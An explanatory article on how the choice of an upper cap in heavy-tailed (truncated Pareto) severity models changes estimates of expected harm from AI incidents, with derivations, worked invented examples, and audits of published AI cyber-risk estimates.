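# How the upper cut-off of a heavy-tailed severity model changes estimates of expected harm from AI

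## Expected harm, severity distributions and heavy tails

Expected harm is the average damage that a class of incidents does over a stated period. Analysts usually compute it by multiplying the number of incidents expected in that period by their mean severity, where severity is the size of the harm from one incident in a unit such as dollars or deaths. This works well when incidents are roughly similar in size. But when a few are thousands of times larger than the rest, the mean depends on losses so rare that the record may not contain any, and the analyst has to decide how large a loss the model allows.

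In an invented example, two analysts have the same record of 60 AI incidents over three years, each costing between $1 million and $1 billion. Both expect 20 incidents a year costing more than $1 million. They fit the same curve to the sizes, with the chance of exceeding an amount falling about fivefold whenever the amount rises tenfold. The first analyst assumes that no incident can cost more than $1 billion. The second sets the maximum at $1 trillion, because an attack on infrastructure might do that much damage. Each counts any loss above the maximum as equal to it. The first analyst estimates a mean severity of about $24 million and an expected harm of about $480 million a year, compared with about $208 million and $4.2 billion for the second.

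The whole gap, a factor of almost nine, comes from losses above $1 billion. If the second analyst is right, such losses occur about once every six years, and a record of 60 incidents would have about a 60% chance of containing none. The record is therefore very weak evidence for choosing between the two maximums.

### Why people want the number

Insurers need an estimate of expected harm to set a price. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) base their premium formula on severity × probability × usage. They then adjust for the system, the sector and the risk that many policyholders suffer losses at once. Insurers also consider variance, because they must hold more capital against more variable losses even when the expected loss is the same.

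AI developers and regulators want estimates of expected harm for a different purpose, to decide how much risk is too much. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers of advanced AI systems by expected harm and fixes the mitigations for each tier in advance. A factor of nine in the estimate could easily move a system from one tier to another. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). That paper also uses expected harm as the basic quantity for cyber and biological misuse, and credits the idea to an earlier proposal.

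Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggested that companies state how much risk they would accept and use that limit to inform their decisions, but not to determine them. The limit can be set on expected harm, but their example sets it on a probability. In that example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The two analysts above would agree on the chance that an incident exceeds any amount below $1 billion, and would disagree only when estimating the mean.

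Data on the severity of AI incidents are poor. Trout and colleagues know of hardly any public incident database that gives exact dollar costs. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity across ten kinds of harm, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats those ratings as ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Averaging the ratings therefore doesn't give a mean severity, and they can't be used to estimate the tail of dollar losses. In practice, analysts borrow the shape of the tail from some other kind of loss.

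### The vocabulary of the tail

Let X be the severity of one incident. Its mean, E[X], is the average of all possible severities, weighted by their probabilities, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean. The survival function gives the exceedance probability P(X > x), the chance that the severity is larger than x, for each value of x. If X cannot be negative, its mean equals the area under the survival function, so a long tail that falls slowly can add a lot to the mean even when the exceedance probabilities along it are small.

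The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of a heavy tail:

P(X > x) = (L / x)^α, for x ≥ L.

Here L is the threshold, the loss above which the power law holds. Most real quantities follow a power law only above some threshold, if they follow one at all. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The two analysts both used L = $1 million and α = 0.7. They disagreed only about the cap, H, which is the largest severity the model allows.

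Published values of α are not always comparable, because papers define the symbol differently. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a standard introduction, uses it for the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus one. An α of 1.8 in that convention is therefore a tail index of 0.8. Without an upper cut-off, a model with that tail index has an infinite mean, while a tail index of 1.8 would give a finite one.

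Heavy tails are usually contrasted with thin tails such as that of the exponential distribution. Under an exponential, the exceedance probability falls by the same factor each time a fixed amount is added to the loss, whereas under a Pareto it does so each time the loss is multiplied by a fixed factor. The table compares losses above the same threshold L. The exponential and the Pareto with α = 2 both have a mean of 2L.

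| Model of losses above L | Mean | Chance of exceeding 10L | Chance of exceeding 100L | Chance of exceeding 1,000L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2L | 1 in 8,100 | about 1 in 10^43 | about 1 in 10^434 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2L | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | infinite | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | infinite | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 126 |

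With an exponential tail, capping losses at a thousand or a million times the threshold makes no practical difference, because losses that large will practically never occur. The choice does matter with a power-law tail and α = 0.7, because about one incident in 126 exceeds the lower cap.

### What an infinite mean is

If losses are divided into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on), each band contributes to the mean roughly its typical loss times the chance of a loss landing in it. From one band to the next, the typical loss is ten times larger and the chance is smaller by a factor of 10^α. If α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below, and the sum settles quickly. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and the sum grows without limit. If α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below. Without a cap, the mean is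 therefore infinite whenever α is 1 or less. The variance depends on the square of the loss, which rises a hundredfold per band, so it is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. In general, the nth moment (the average of the loss raised to the nth power) is infinite exactly when α is n or less.

Such values are common in records of large losses. Chen and Wang (2024) collected estimates of the tail index from many fields in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, about the same for losses from nuclear accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. For banks' operational losses (from failed processes, fraud and the like), one study found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so. None of these estimates is for AI incidents. The two analysts used 0.7 because cyber losses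 are perhaps the closest comparison, but the resemblance is a guess.

Every recorded loss is finite, so the average of any record is finite, even if the model of severity has an infinite mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains this by imagining that someone repeatedly collects the same number of observations and averages each collection. Most of the averages are moderate, but occasionally one is enormous because its collection includes a huge observation, and the average of all the averages keeps growing as the repetitions increase. An infinite mean is therefore a property of a model, and it implies that the averages of longer and longer records do not settle towards any level.

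In a record of n incidents, the largest loss is typically around the size that one incident in n exceeds, which is L × n^(1/α) under the Pareto model. With the analysts' tail, that is about $350 million for 60 incidents and about $9 billion for 600. When the number of incidents grows tenfold, the largest loss and the total both become about 27 times as large, so the average loss per incident nearly triples even though the underlying distribution has not changed.

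A rising maximum loss is weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in the public record, which includes an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 and, by 2025, a lawsuit over contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They conclude that AI agent losses *could* become heavy-tailed, with rare and severe events dominating expected loss. They may well be right, but their own index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, so the worst case on record would have grown even with an unchanged heavy tail.

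### Why a finite world does not settle the matter

The harm from one incident has some upper bound H, because the world holds a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, so its mean and variance are finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, make this point about wars, operational losses and environmental damage. Even if H is very large, a fitted model with an infinite mean must be wrong somewhere. They add that the bounded and unbounded tails are practically indistinguishable until losses come close to H. A record whose largest loss is far below H will therefore look as if it came from a distribution with an infinite mean, and will provide almost no information about the value of H.

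Chen and Wang accept that money is finite but still defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the observed losses better. They warn that putting a bound on such a model "may give varying or even misleading results". The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a bound guarantees that a mean exists but does not make the mean insensitive to the bound. When α is below 1, the higher bands contribute the most to the mean, so the point where the bands stop largely determines the estimate.

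The LessWrong post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month, which faces about N million dollars of claims once every N^1.5 months. The post gives its expected loss as infinite. This requires 1.5 to be the exponent of the density, so that the tail index is 0.5. If claims of N million dollars *or more* arrived once every N^1.5 months, the tail index would be 1.5 and the expected loss would be finite. One commenter objected that the insurer cannot lose more than the total value of the buildings it covers, say $10 billion. That limit makes the expected loss finite, and the commenter concluded that the company is profitable.

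The first step is correct, but it doesn't follow that the insurer is profitable. Suppose the power law with a tail index of 0.5 holds from $1 million upwards. If the analyst deletes every outcome above $10 billion and rescales the remaining probabilities, mean claims come to $100 million a month, forty times the revenue. The mean would be $10 million with a bound of $100 million, and $1 billion with a bound of $1 trillion. The insurer can at least work out its bound from a list of buildings, whereas someone estimating the harm from AI incidents usually has nothing so definite.

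### Three things that people call truncation

The word "truncation" causes a good deal of confusion because people use it for three things that affect an estimate quite differently: an upper cap on possible losses, the minimum size at which a loss is recorded, and the limit in an insurance policy.

Setting an upper cap H means assuming, at least within the model, that no incident does more harm than H. Strictly, truncation means deleting the losses above H and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The two analysts instead counted each larger loss as exactly H. Trout and colleagues mean an upper cap when they write that a system has a "meaningfully truncated" tail risk if it withstands sustained attacks by testers. Such tests can show that certain large losses are hard to cause, but the worst failure testers produce is only a lower bound on the worst possible failure.

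A reporting threshold affects the lower end of the distribution, because databases of operational losses typically leave out anything below a set amount. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly, in *Addressing the impact of data truncation and parameter uncertainty on operational risk*, simulated what happens when an analyst fits a model to such a record as if it were complete. In all practical cases, this fit understated the annual loss that a bank would exceed one year in a thousand. A simpler error in estimating expected harm is to combine a frequency from one threshold with a mean from another. If the analysts' power law continued down to $100,000, there would be about 100 incidents a year above that amount, against 20 above $1 million. Multiplying the 100 by the mean severity of incidents above $1 million would overstate the harm several times over. The reporting threshold may also differ from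 L, since the power law may begin well above the smallest loss on record.

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays but does not reduce the harm. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates an insurance market in which the insurer covers a share of each AI loss above a deductible, up to a limit, and the firm bears the rest. Suppose an insurer covered all 20 incidents a year in the opening example, with no deductible and a limit of $10 million on each. Its expected payment would be about $4.3 million per incident, or $86 million a year, under either analyst's cap, because both caps are far above the limit. The insurer could therefore price the policy without deciding which analyst is right. A regulator who used the $86 million as an estimate of expected harm would leave out most of the harm by the first analyst's estimate and nearly all of it by the second's.

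## How the mean and the variance change with the cap

Anyone estimating the whole harm, not just an insurer's share, needs to know how fast the mean rises with the cap. A short formula gives this rate for a truncated Pareto distribution.

The example used from here on is invented. Incidents costing at least $1 million (L) happen 10 times a year, and their severity has a tail index of 0.8. Unlike the two analysts in the opening example, the analyst here imposes the cap by truncation in the strict sense. The last column gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in dollars.

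| Cap H | Mean severity | Expected harm per year | Standard deviation of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $12.0 million | $120 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $36.0 million | $360 million | $816 million |
| $100 trillion | $155 million | $1.55 billion | $51.5 billion |

Clark (2013), in *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution*, gives two practical reasons why insurers truncate the distribution. An uncapped Pareto leaves a real chance of losses that are unreasonable or physically impossible, and its mean or variance may not exist. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) also gives the first reason. Neither reason determines where to put the cap, and Clark accepts that analysts may disagree about what is possible.

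### Deriving the mean and the second moment

Under the uncapped Pareto, the chance that a loss is no larger than H is 1 − (L/H)^α. Truncation divides the density (the probability per dollar at each loss x) by that chance, so that the probabilities between L and H sum to one:

f(x) = α L^α x^(−α−1) / [1 − (L/H)^α], for L ≤ x ≤ H.

The mean is the integral of x f(x) from L to H. Multiplying by x turns x^(−α−1) into x^(−α), and the integral of x^(−α) between L and H is (H^(1−α) − L^(1−α)) / (1 − α), provided that α is not 1. With h = H/L, the ratio of the cap to the threshold, this gives

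E[X] = L × α/(1−α) × (h^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − h^(−α)).

In the running example with the $1 billion cap, h is 1,000 and α/(1−α) is 4. Since 1,000^0.2 is 3.98, the numerator is 4 × 2.98 = 11.92. Dividing by 0.996 gives a mean of $12.0 million.

When α is exactly 1, the integrand is 1/x and its integral is a logarithm:

E[X] = L × ln h / (1 − 1/h).

The second moment, E[X²], takes the same steps with x² in place of x:

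E[X²] = L² × α/(2−α) × (h^(2−α) − 1) / (1 − h^(−α)).

The variance is E[X²] − E[X]². With the $1 billion cap and L = 1, that is 2,664 − 143 = 2,521, so the standard deviation is about 50. At α = 2 the formula for E[X²] contains a logarithm, as the formula for the mean does at α = 1. Zaninetti and Ferraro (2007), in *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications*, give equivalent formulas, including both logarithmic cases, and apply the distribution to the masses of stars and the diameters of asteroids.

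Clark lists some special cases that are useful for checking a spreadsheet. At α = 1/2, the truncated mean is √(L × H), the geometric average of the threshold and the cap. The fire insurer's mean claim was therefore $100 million, with a threshold of $1 million and a cap of $10 billion. At α = 2, the mean is the harmonic average, 2/(1/L + 1/H), which is close to 2L when H is large.

The denominator, 1 − h^(−α), is very close to 1 in all of these cases. As Zaninetti and Ferraro point out, the truncated and untruncated densities differ only by this constant factor below the cap. In the running example, moving the cap from $1 billion to $100 billion triples the mean but lowers the probability of every range of losses below $1 billion by about 0.4%.

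### Three regimes for the mean

If α is below 1, the term h^(1−α) grows without limit as h increases. For large h the mean is roughly L × α/(1−α) × h^(1−α), so it rises roughly in proportion to the cap raised to the power 1 − α. That power is only 0.2 in the running example, but the mean still rises thirteenfold across the table because the caps span a factor of 100,000.

Under the middle cap, the mean is $36.0 million. Incidents costing less than $10 million make up 84% of all incidents but contribute about 6% of the mean. Incidents costing between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute 41%, although only about one incident in 1,900 is that large. At 10 incidents a year, one such incident would happen about every 190 years.

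When α = 1, the mean grows with the logarithm of the cap H, so each tenfold increase in H adds about 2.3L, or $2.3 million.

If α is above 1, h^(1−α) shrinks towards zero as h grows, and the mean converges to αL/(α−1). The convergence can be very slow. The next table gives mean severity in millions of dollars, with L still at $1 million.

| Tail index α | H = $1 billion | H = $100 billion | H = $100 trillion | No cap |
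|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 155 | infinite |
| 1 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 18.4 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3 |

When α is above 1, losses larger than H account for a share h^(1−α) of the uncapped mean. For α = 1.1, half of the uncapped mean comes from losses above a thousand times the threshold, and 25% from losses above a million times the threshold. The share falls to 10% only with a cap of ten billion times the threshold, which here is $10,000 trillion.

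Even when the mean is finite without a cap, ignoring the cap can greatly overstate expected harm. An analyst who estimates α = 1.1 and uses the uncapped formula because the mean exists will report $11 million. If no incident can cost more than $1 billion, the true mean is half that.

Clark tabulates mean severity for losses above $1 million, with lower caps than those in the running example. His figures, rounded and in millions of dollars, are:

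| Tail index α | H = $10 million | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million | about $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.84 | 4.07 | 5.26 | 6.70 | 13.9 |
| 1.05 | 2.51 | 3.23 | 3.79 | 4.35 | 6.14 |
| 1.35 | 2.23 | 2.64 | 2.89 | 3.09 | 3.51 |
| 1.65 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.34 | 2.41 | 2.51 |
| 1.95 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.05 |

At α = 0.75 the mean rises almost fivefold from the lowest cap to the highest, while at α = 1.95 it hardly changes. At α = 1.05 the uncapped mean is $21 million, but the mean rises more slowly across these caps than at α = 0.75, which could give the false impression that it levels off near $6 million.

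With a cap of $10 million, the mean at α = 0.75 is only 1.5 times the mean at α = 1.95. With a cap of about $1 billion, it is 6.8 times as large, so an error in estimating α changes the estimated mean more when the cap is high.

### The variance is sensitive for longer

When α is below 2, the second moment grows as the cap raised to the power 2 − α. In the running example that power is 1.2, so raising the cap tenfold multiplies the second moment by about sixteen and the standard deviation by about four. Under the middle cap, incidents above $10 billion account for 94% of the second moment.

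Clark gives a recurrence in which the second moment at tail index α equals the mean at α multiplied by the mean at α − 1. If α is 1.5, the second factor is the mean at a tail index of 0.5, and this mean rises as the square root of the cap.

Between α = 1 and α = 2, therefore, the mean can be stable while the variance still depends heavily on the cap. At α = 1.5, the mean under a $1 billion cap is within about 3% of its uncapped value. The standard deviation is $9 million under that cap, $31 million with a $100 billion cap and $173 million with a $100 trillion cap. Someone who needs only expected harm could ignore the choice among these caps, but an insurer that uses the variance to decide how much capital to hold could not.

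The cap also affects annual totals. If incidents happen independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the variance of a year's total harm is the expected number of incidents that year times the second moment of severity. In the running example, the standard deviation of annual harm is about $163 million under the lowest cap, $2.6 billion under the middle one and $163 billion under the highest.

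### Elasticity as a diagnostic

The elasticity of the mean to the cap is the percentage by which the mean rises when the cap rises by 1%. The analyst can find it for any model, without a formula, by doubling the cap and recomputing the mean. The elasticity is then the logarithm of the ratio of the new mean to the old one, divided by the logarithm of 2. Doubling the $100 billion cap in the running example raises the mean from $36.0 million to $41.9 million, a ratio of 1.165, so the elasticity is about 0.22.

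For a truncated Pareto with α other than 1, the exact elasticity is

(1−α) / (1 − h^(−(1−α))) − α / (h^α − 1),

and at α = 1 it is 1/ln h − 1/(h − 1). For any truncated severity distribution with a density f at the cap, after rescaling, it is

H × f(H) × (H − E[X]) / E[X].

This is because raising the cap slightly adds some losses of size H, and after rescaling, each one replaces an average loss.

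In the running example, the elasticity is 0.26 at a $1 billion cap, 0.22 at $100 billion and 0.21 at $100 trillion. When α is below 1, the elasticity approaches 1 − α (0.2 here) as the cap rises, so the mean remains sensitive to the cap however high it is set. If α is 1 or more, the elasticity approaches zero as the cap rises, and at α = 1.5 it is already 0.016 with a $1 billion cap.

Expected harm has the same elasticity as the mean, because the number of incidents above L does not depend on the cap. The elasticity of the second moment is much higher and, if α is below 2, approaches 2 − α as the cap rises.

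The mean changes by roughly the ratio of the caps raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.22, doubling the cap raises the mean by only about 17%, but disagreements about the worst possible AI incident can easily span several powers of ten. The elasticity is therefore only useful together with a range of plausible caps. It is also local, meaning that it describes the effect of small changes around a particular cap. At α = 1.1 and a $1 billion cap, the elasticity is only 0.10, yet removing the cap altogether would double the mean.

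### The bias from a wrong cap

Suppose a true maximum severity exists and the analyst's cap differs from it. The bias is the mean under the analyst's cap minus the mean under the true cap. If α and L stay fixed, raising the cap H adds only losses larger than the current mean, so the truncated mean always rises. A cap that is too low therefore understates expected harm and one that is too high overstates it, whatever the tail index.

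For α below 1 and large caps, the ratio of the estimated mean to the true mean is roughly the ratio of the assumed cap to the true cap, raised to the power 1 − α. If the true cap in the running example is $100 billion, a cap a hundred times too low gives a mean of $12.0 million and understates expected harm by $240 million a year. A cap a hundred times too high gives a mean of $96 million and overstates expected harm by about $600 million a year. The two errors are similar in proportion (factors of 3.0 and 2.7), but the overstatement is about two and a half times as large in dollars. Setting a very high cap to avoid ruling anything out therefore risks a large overstatement, so it is not a neutral default.

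Refitting the tail for each cap may cancel part of the bias, because the estimate of α is smaller when the cap is lower. In Clark's example of earthquake deaths, the estimate falls from 0.90 without a cap to 0.57 with a cap of about 437,000 deaths.

### How many incidents it takes to learn the mean

Averaging recorded losses is an alternative to calculating the mean from the formula, but without a cap the average never settles when α is 1 or below. Chen and Wang note that methods that rely on its settling, such as Monte Carlo simulation, also fail in that case. With any finite cap, the law of large numbers holds and the average converges to the mean, though how long that takes depends on the cap.

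The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of a single loss divided by the square root of the number of losses, n. For the standard error to be 10% of the mean, n must be

n = (standard deviation / (0.1 × mean))².

In the running example, this is about 1,800 incidents under the $1 billion cap, 51,000 under the $100 billion cap and 11 million under the $100 trillion cap. At 10 incidents a year, 1,800 incidents would take about 180 years and 51,000 would take about 5,100 years.

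For α below 1, the required number of incidents rises roughly as H^α. The chance that an uncapped loss exceeds H falls at the same rate, so the record must be long enough to contain losses near the cap. With the numbers of incidents just given, it would contain on average between three and five losses in the upper half of the permitted range. The same arithmetic applies to simulated losses, and a simulation of 10,000 incidents under the middle cap still has a standard error of 23% of the mean.

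A short record can greatly underestimate the mean without the standard error showing it, because the analyst estimates both from the same losses. Under the $100 billion cap, a ten-year record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing no loss above $316 million, although such losses supply about three quarters of the mean. Records without one have an average loss of about $8.7 million, and from a typical spread of losses the analyst would calculate a standard error of about $2.4 million. The true mean, $36.0 million, is more than eleven of these standard errors higher.

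### Spreading losses over many incidents

Insurers usually reduce their risk by taking small shares of many independent losses, but this increases their risk of very large losses when the losses are uncapped and the tail index α is 1 or below. Suppose an insurer can bear either one whole loss or a tenth of each of ten independent losses, all with α = 0.8. One of the ten must be ten times as large to do the insurer the same damage as the whole loss, which makes it less likely by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Since any of the ten could be that large, the insurer that spreads its exposure is about 1.6 times as likely to lose more than any given very large amount. With α above 1, a loss ten times as large would be more than ten times less likely, so spreading would help.

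Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*. For independent Pareto losses with the same α, at 1 or below, spreading a fixed total exposure more evenly raises the chance of exceeding every amount above the smallest possible loss, not only very large amounts. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows more generally that spreading always raises the chance of exceeding amounts near zero. Under certain conditions, which some infinite-mean losses meet, it raises the chance of exceeding all amounts.

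*Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) sets out several classes of losses, wider than the Pareto, for which one whole loss is also safer in this sense than a spread portfolio. Subtracting a fixed deductible from a loss leaves it in the same class, so spreading is still less safe when there is a deductible.

A cap ends the reversal in its full form. With any cap the mean is finite, and both portfolios have the same mean because their total exposure is the same. A portfolio that was more likely than the other to exceed every amount would have a higher mean, so neither can be. But Chen and colleagues show that much of the reversal remains when the insurer counts every loss above a high cap as equal to the cap. With a $100 billion cap and a $1 million threshold, their result implies that an insurer bearing half of each of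 two losses is at least as likely to lose more than any given amount between $1 million and $10 billion as one bearing 90% of one loss and 10% of the other.

The running example, with its truncated tail and $100 billion cap, behaves similarly. An insurer bearing one whole loss has a 0.39% chance of losing more than $1 billion, while one bearing a tenth of each of ten losses has a chance of at least 0.53%. But spreading lowers the chance of losing more than $10 billion from 0.053% to about 0.0003%, because the ten losses together would have to exceed $100 billion and no single loss can. Spreading also lowers the standard deviation, from $816 million to $258 million.

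Whether a finite cap restores the benefit of spreading losses thus depends on how large a loss the insurer fears. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, reached this conclusion for a related family of heavy-tailed losses. They argue that a cap can change the outcome of a portfolio of n losses only if at least one loss exceeds the cap, and the chance of this is at most n times the chance for one loss. If that chance is small compared with the extra risk that spreading creates without the cap, spreading still raises the chance of passing the feared amount. The cap must be higher for this to hold with more losses, so with the same cap, spreading can do harm when there are few losses to share and become worthwhile when there are many.

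They contrast this with an insurer that weighs all outcomes and is averse to risk throughout. Once losses are capped, such an insurer always gains by spreading them. Ibragimov and Walden allow one exception, an insurer whose aversion to further losses weakens when losses are already very large, as happens in effect when limited liability protects its owners from the rest. Spreading losses may still leave such an insurer worse off, even with a cap. These comparisons also assume that the losses are independent, or nearly so. If ten losses come from one flaw in an AI model that all ten policyholders use, they may all be large together, and spreading them then protects the insurer much less.

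## Finding the cap in a published AI risk estimate

Nobody can test how an estimate responds to its cap without first finding the cap, and published estimates of AI risk often don't state one. An unstated limit, or implicit cap, can come from a fixed harm figure, a bounded distribution, a discarded percentile or a simulation that stopped too early. These steps will usually find it:

1. Find the severity term. This is the factor measured in dollars or deaths per incident, and it may sit in an appendix or inside an annual total.
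2. Establish what its distribution describes. A range can show how much incidents differ from one another, or only how unsure somebody is about their average.
3. Work out the largest severity that the calculation can produce. Where several limits apply, the lowest one counts.
4. Find out who chose that value, and on what evidence. Sometimes the answer is a piece of software.
5. Raise the value, leave everything else alone and recompute expected harm. If the result doesn't move, look for a lower cap elsewhere before calling the estimate robust.

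### A fixed harm per incident

Anterola and colleagues estimate the annual harm from each of ten kinds of cyber attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. The table shows five of the ten, before any increase from AI, with attempts and success rates multiplied to give the expected number of successful attacks.

| Kind of attack | Successes per year | Harm per success | Annual harm |
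|---|---|---|---|
| Credential phishing | 8 million | $10,000 | $80 billion |
| Enterprise ransomware | 25,000 | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Supply-chain compromise | 70 | $500 million | $35 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 6 | $3 billion | $18 billion |
| Strategic national-scale compromise | 1.2 | $10 billion | $12 billion |

The severity term is easy to find here. It is a single value for each kind of attack, not a distribution, and the largest value is $10 billion. That figure is the paper's own illustration, and the ten rows were adjusted to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the world's annual cybercrime damage.

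Anterola and colleagues define the harm per success as an expected value, so their $10 billion figure need not be the model's cap on severity. If it already allowed for the rare national-scale attack that costs $1 trillion, multiplying by it would give the correct expected harm. But the cap can't be worked out from the mean alone. Suppose that enterprise ransomware losses, with their mean of $4 million, follow a truncated Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.8. If the power law starts at $1 million, that mean implies a cap of about $27 million. If it starts at $100,000, the cap is about $16 billion.

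The ten fixed values imply a rough tail. As the cost rises from $50 million to $10 billion, a factor of 200, the number of successful attacks at least that costly falls from about 577 a year to 1.2, a factor of about 480, which corresponds to a power law with a tail index of about 1.2. If that tail continued past $10 billion with no cap, attacks above that level would cost $60 billion on average, and the last row of the table would be $72 billion instead of $12 billion. Truncating the tail at $1 trillion would make it about $44 billion. The index is no better than the guesses it comes from, but the calculation shows how much the last row could be leaving out.

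Whether this matters depends on which result the reader uses. For Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion in additional annual harm if anyone can use the model through a public interface. They hold the harm per success fixed, so AI can add attempts and change success rates but can't make a successful attack worse. They also assume that AI leads to only 0.00024 successful national-scale attacks a year, or about one every 4,200 years. At $10 billion each, these attacks add $2.4 million to the annual estimate. At $1 trillion each, they would add $240 million, which is still less than 0.4% of the $67.9 billion. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks.

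If only vetted customers have access, the estimate is about $0.32 billion a year, which is closer to the $1 billion reference level that Anterola and colleagues use. A national-scale compromise would have to cost about $32 trillion on average to push the total over that level. But this reassuring figure assumes that only 0.1% of the extra attempts succeed, which is another guess. If 10% succeeded, as in the paper's baseline without AI, an average of about $320 billion would be enough. Anyone who varies the cap to check the estimate should therefore also vary the probability of the largest incidents.

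The paper's sensitivity analysis varies the $500 billion total between $100 billion and $1 trillion. That scales every row by the same factor, so it doesn't test the largest harm separately. Fitting the rows to a fixed total can also hide the cap completely. If the harm from a national-scale compromise rose to $100 billion, its row would grow by $108 billion, and the other rows together would have to shrink by that much to keep the sum at $500 billion.

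### Ranges supplied by experts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, sets out six steps that lead from an attack scenario to an estimate of annual harm. A second SaferAI paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. For each quantity, including the damage from a successful attack, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states a confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies within the range.

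For damage, both papers fit a PERT distribution to these answers. It is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, and if m is its most likely value, its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The expert supplies m, and a numerical routine searches for the a and b that best reproduce the expert's range. The routine therefore sets a hard maximum on the damage term. Murray and colleagues consider a bounded distribution an advantage because it rules out impossible values. They mention the gamma and lognormal distributions as alternatives for costs, but use the beta family throughout to keep the method simple.

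The maximum, b, cannot be far above the highest value the expert called plausible. In any PERT distribution, the 95th percentile lies at least 45% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. So if an expert is 90% confident in a range and the fit treats the highest plausible value as the 95th percentile, b is at most about 2.2 times that value. At 50% confidence, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two ends, the limit is about 4.1 times that value.

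The mean is also quite sensitive to the maximum, b. With a and m fixed, its elasticity with respect to b is b / (a + 4m + b), which approaches 1 when b is far above the best guess, m. In the running example, which has a truncated Pareto tail, the elasticity was only about 0.2. Anyone with the fitted values can compute this without rerunning the model.

The second step of the audit shows that the maximum b limits how high the average damage could be, although the discussion so far has treated it as a cap on severity. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for their uncertainty about the *average* damage, and tell them not to describe the variation between attacks. The fit therefore places no limit on the damage from a single attack. Any such limit exists only in the range of attacks an expert pictured before giving an average.

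The running example shows how hard that question is. Mean severity was $12 million with a $1 billion cap, $36 million with a $100 billion cap and $155 million with a $100 trillion cap. An expert who knew the threshold and the tail index exactly, but not the cap, might give those three figures as the minimum, best guess and maximum. The PERT mean would then be about $52 million. An expert who had never considered losses above $1 billion would answer about $12 million, perhaps with a narrow range, and the fitted distribution would not show that larger losses had been left out.

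Both papers acknowledge the problem. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk when tails are fat, and advise modelling tail risks separately. In the cyber study, they say that damage per attack in particular probably has a fat tail, and they doubt that experts can intuitively allow for extreme events when estimating a mean.

Their results show how the upper end of a range can affect estimated harm. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, estimated harm *fell* when attackers gained access to the best AI systems of the time. The researchers give two reasons. The language models used as simulated experts rated current AI tools as a possible hindrance to the attackers. These simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean further.

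Suppose, using invented numbers, that baseline damage runs from $0.5 million to $20 million and is most likely $1 million. Its mean is $4.1 million. If the range with AI runs from $0.8 million to $4 million, the mean drops to $1.6 million even though the most likely value rises to $1.2 million. The mean drops because the maximum is lower, which readers could see by comparing the fitted maxima. Anyone reading only the two means would conclude that AI makes attacks less harmful.

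The fourth step is to find out who chose the values. In this study, nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the others, Murray and colleagues used a language model with five invented expert profiles, and one human expert checked its answers. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates for quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. The two groups' estimates of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, were much closer. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the disagreement about unbounded quantities is a good reason to follow that advice.

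### The same answers with a different distribution

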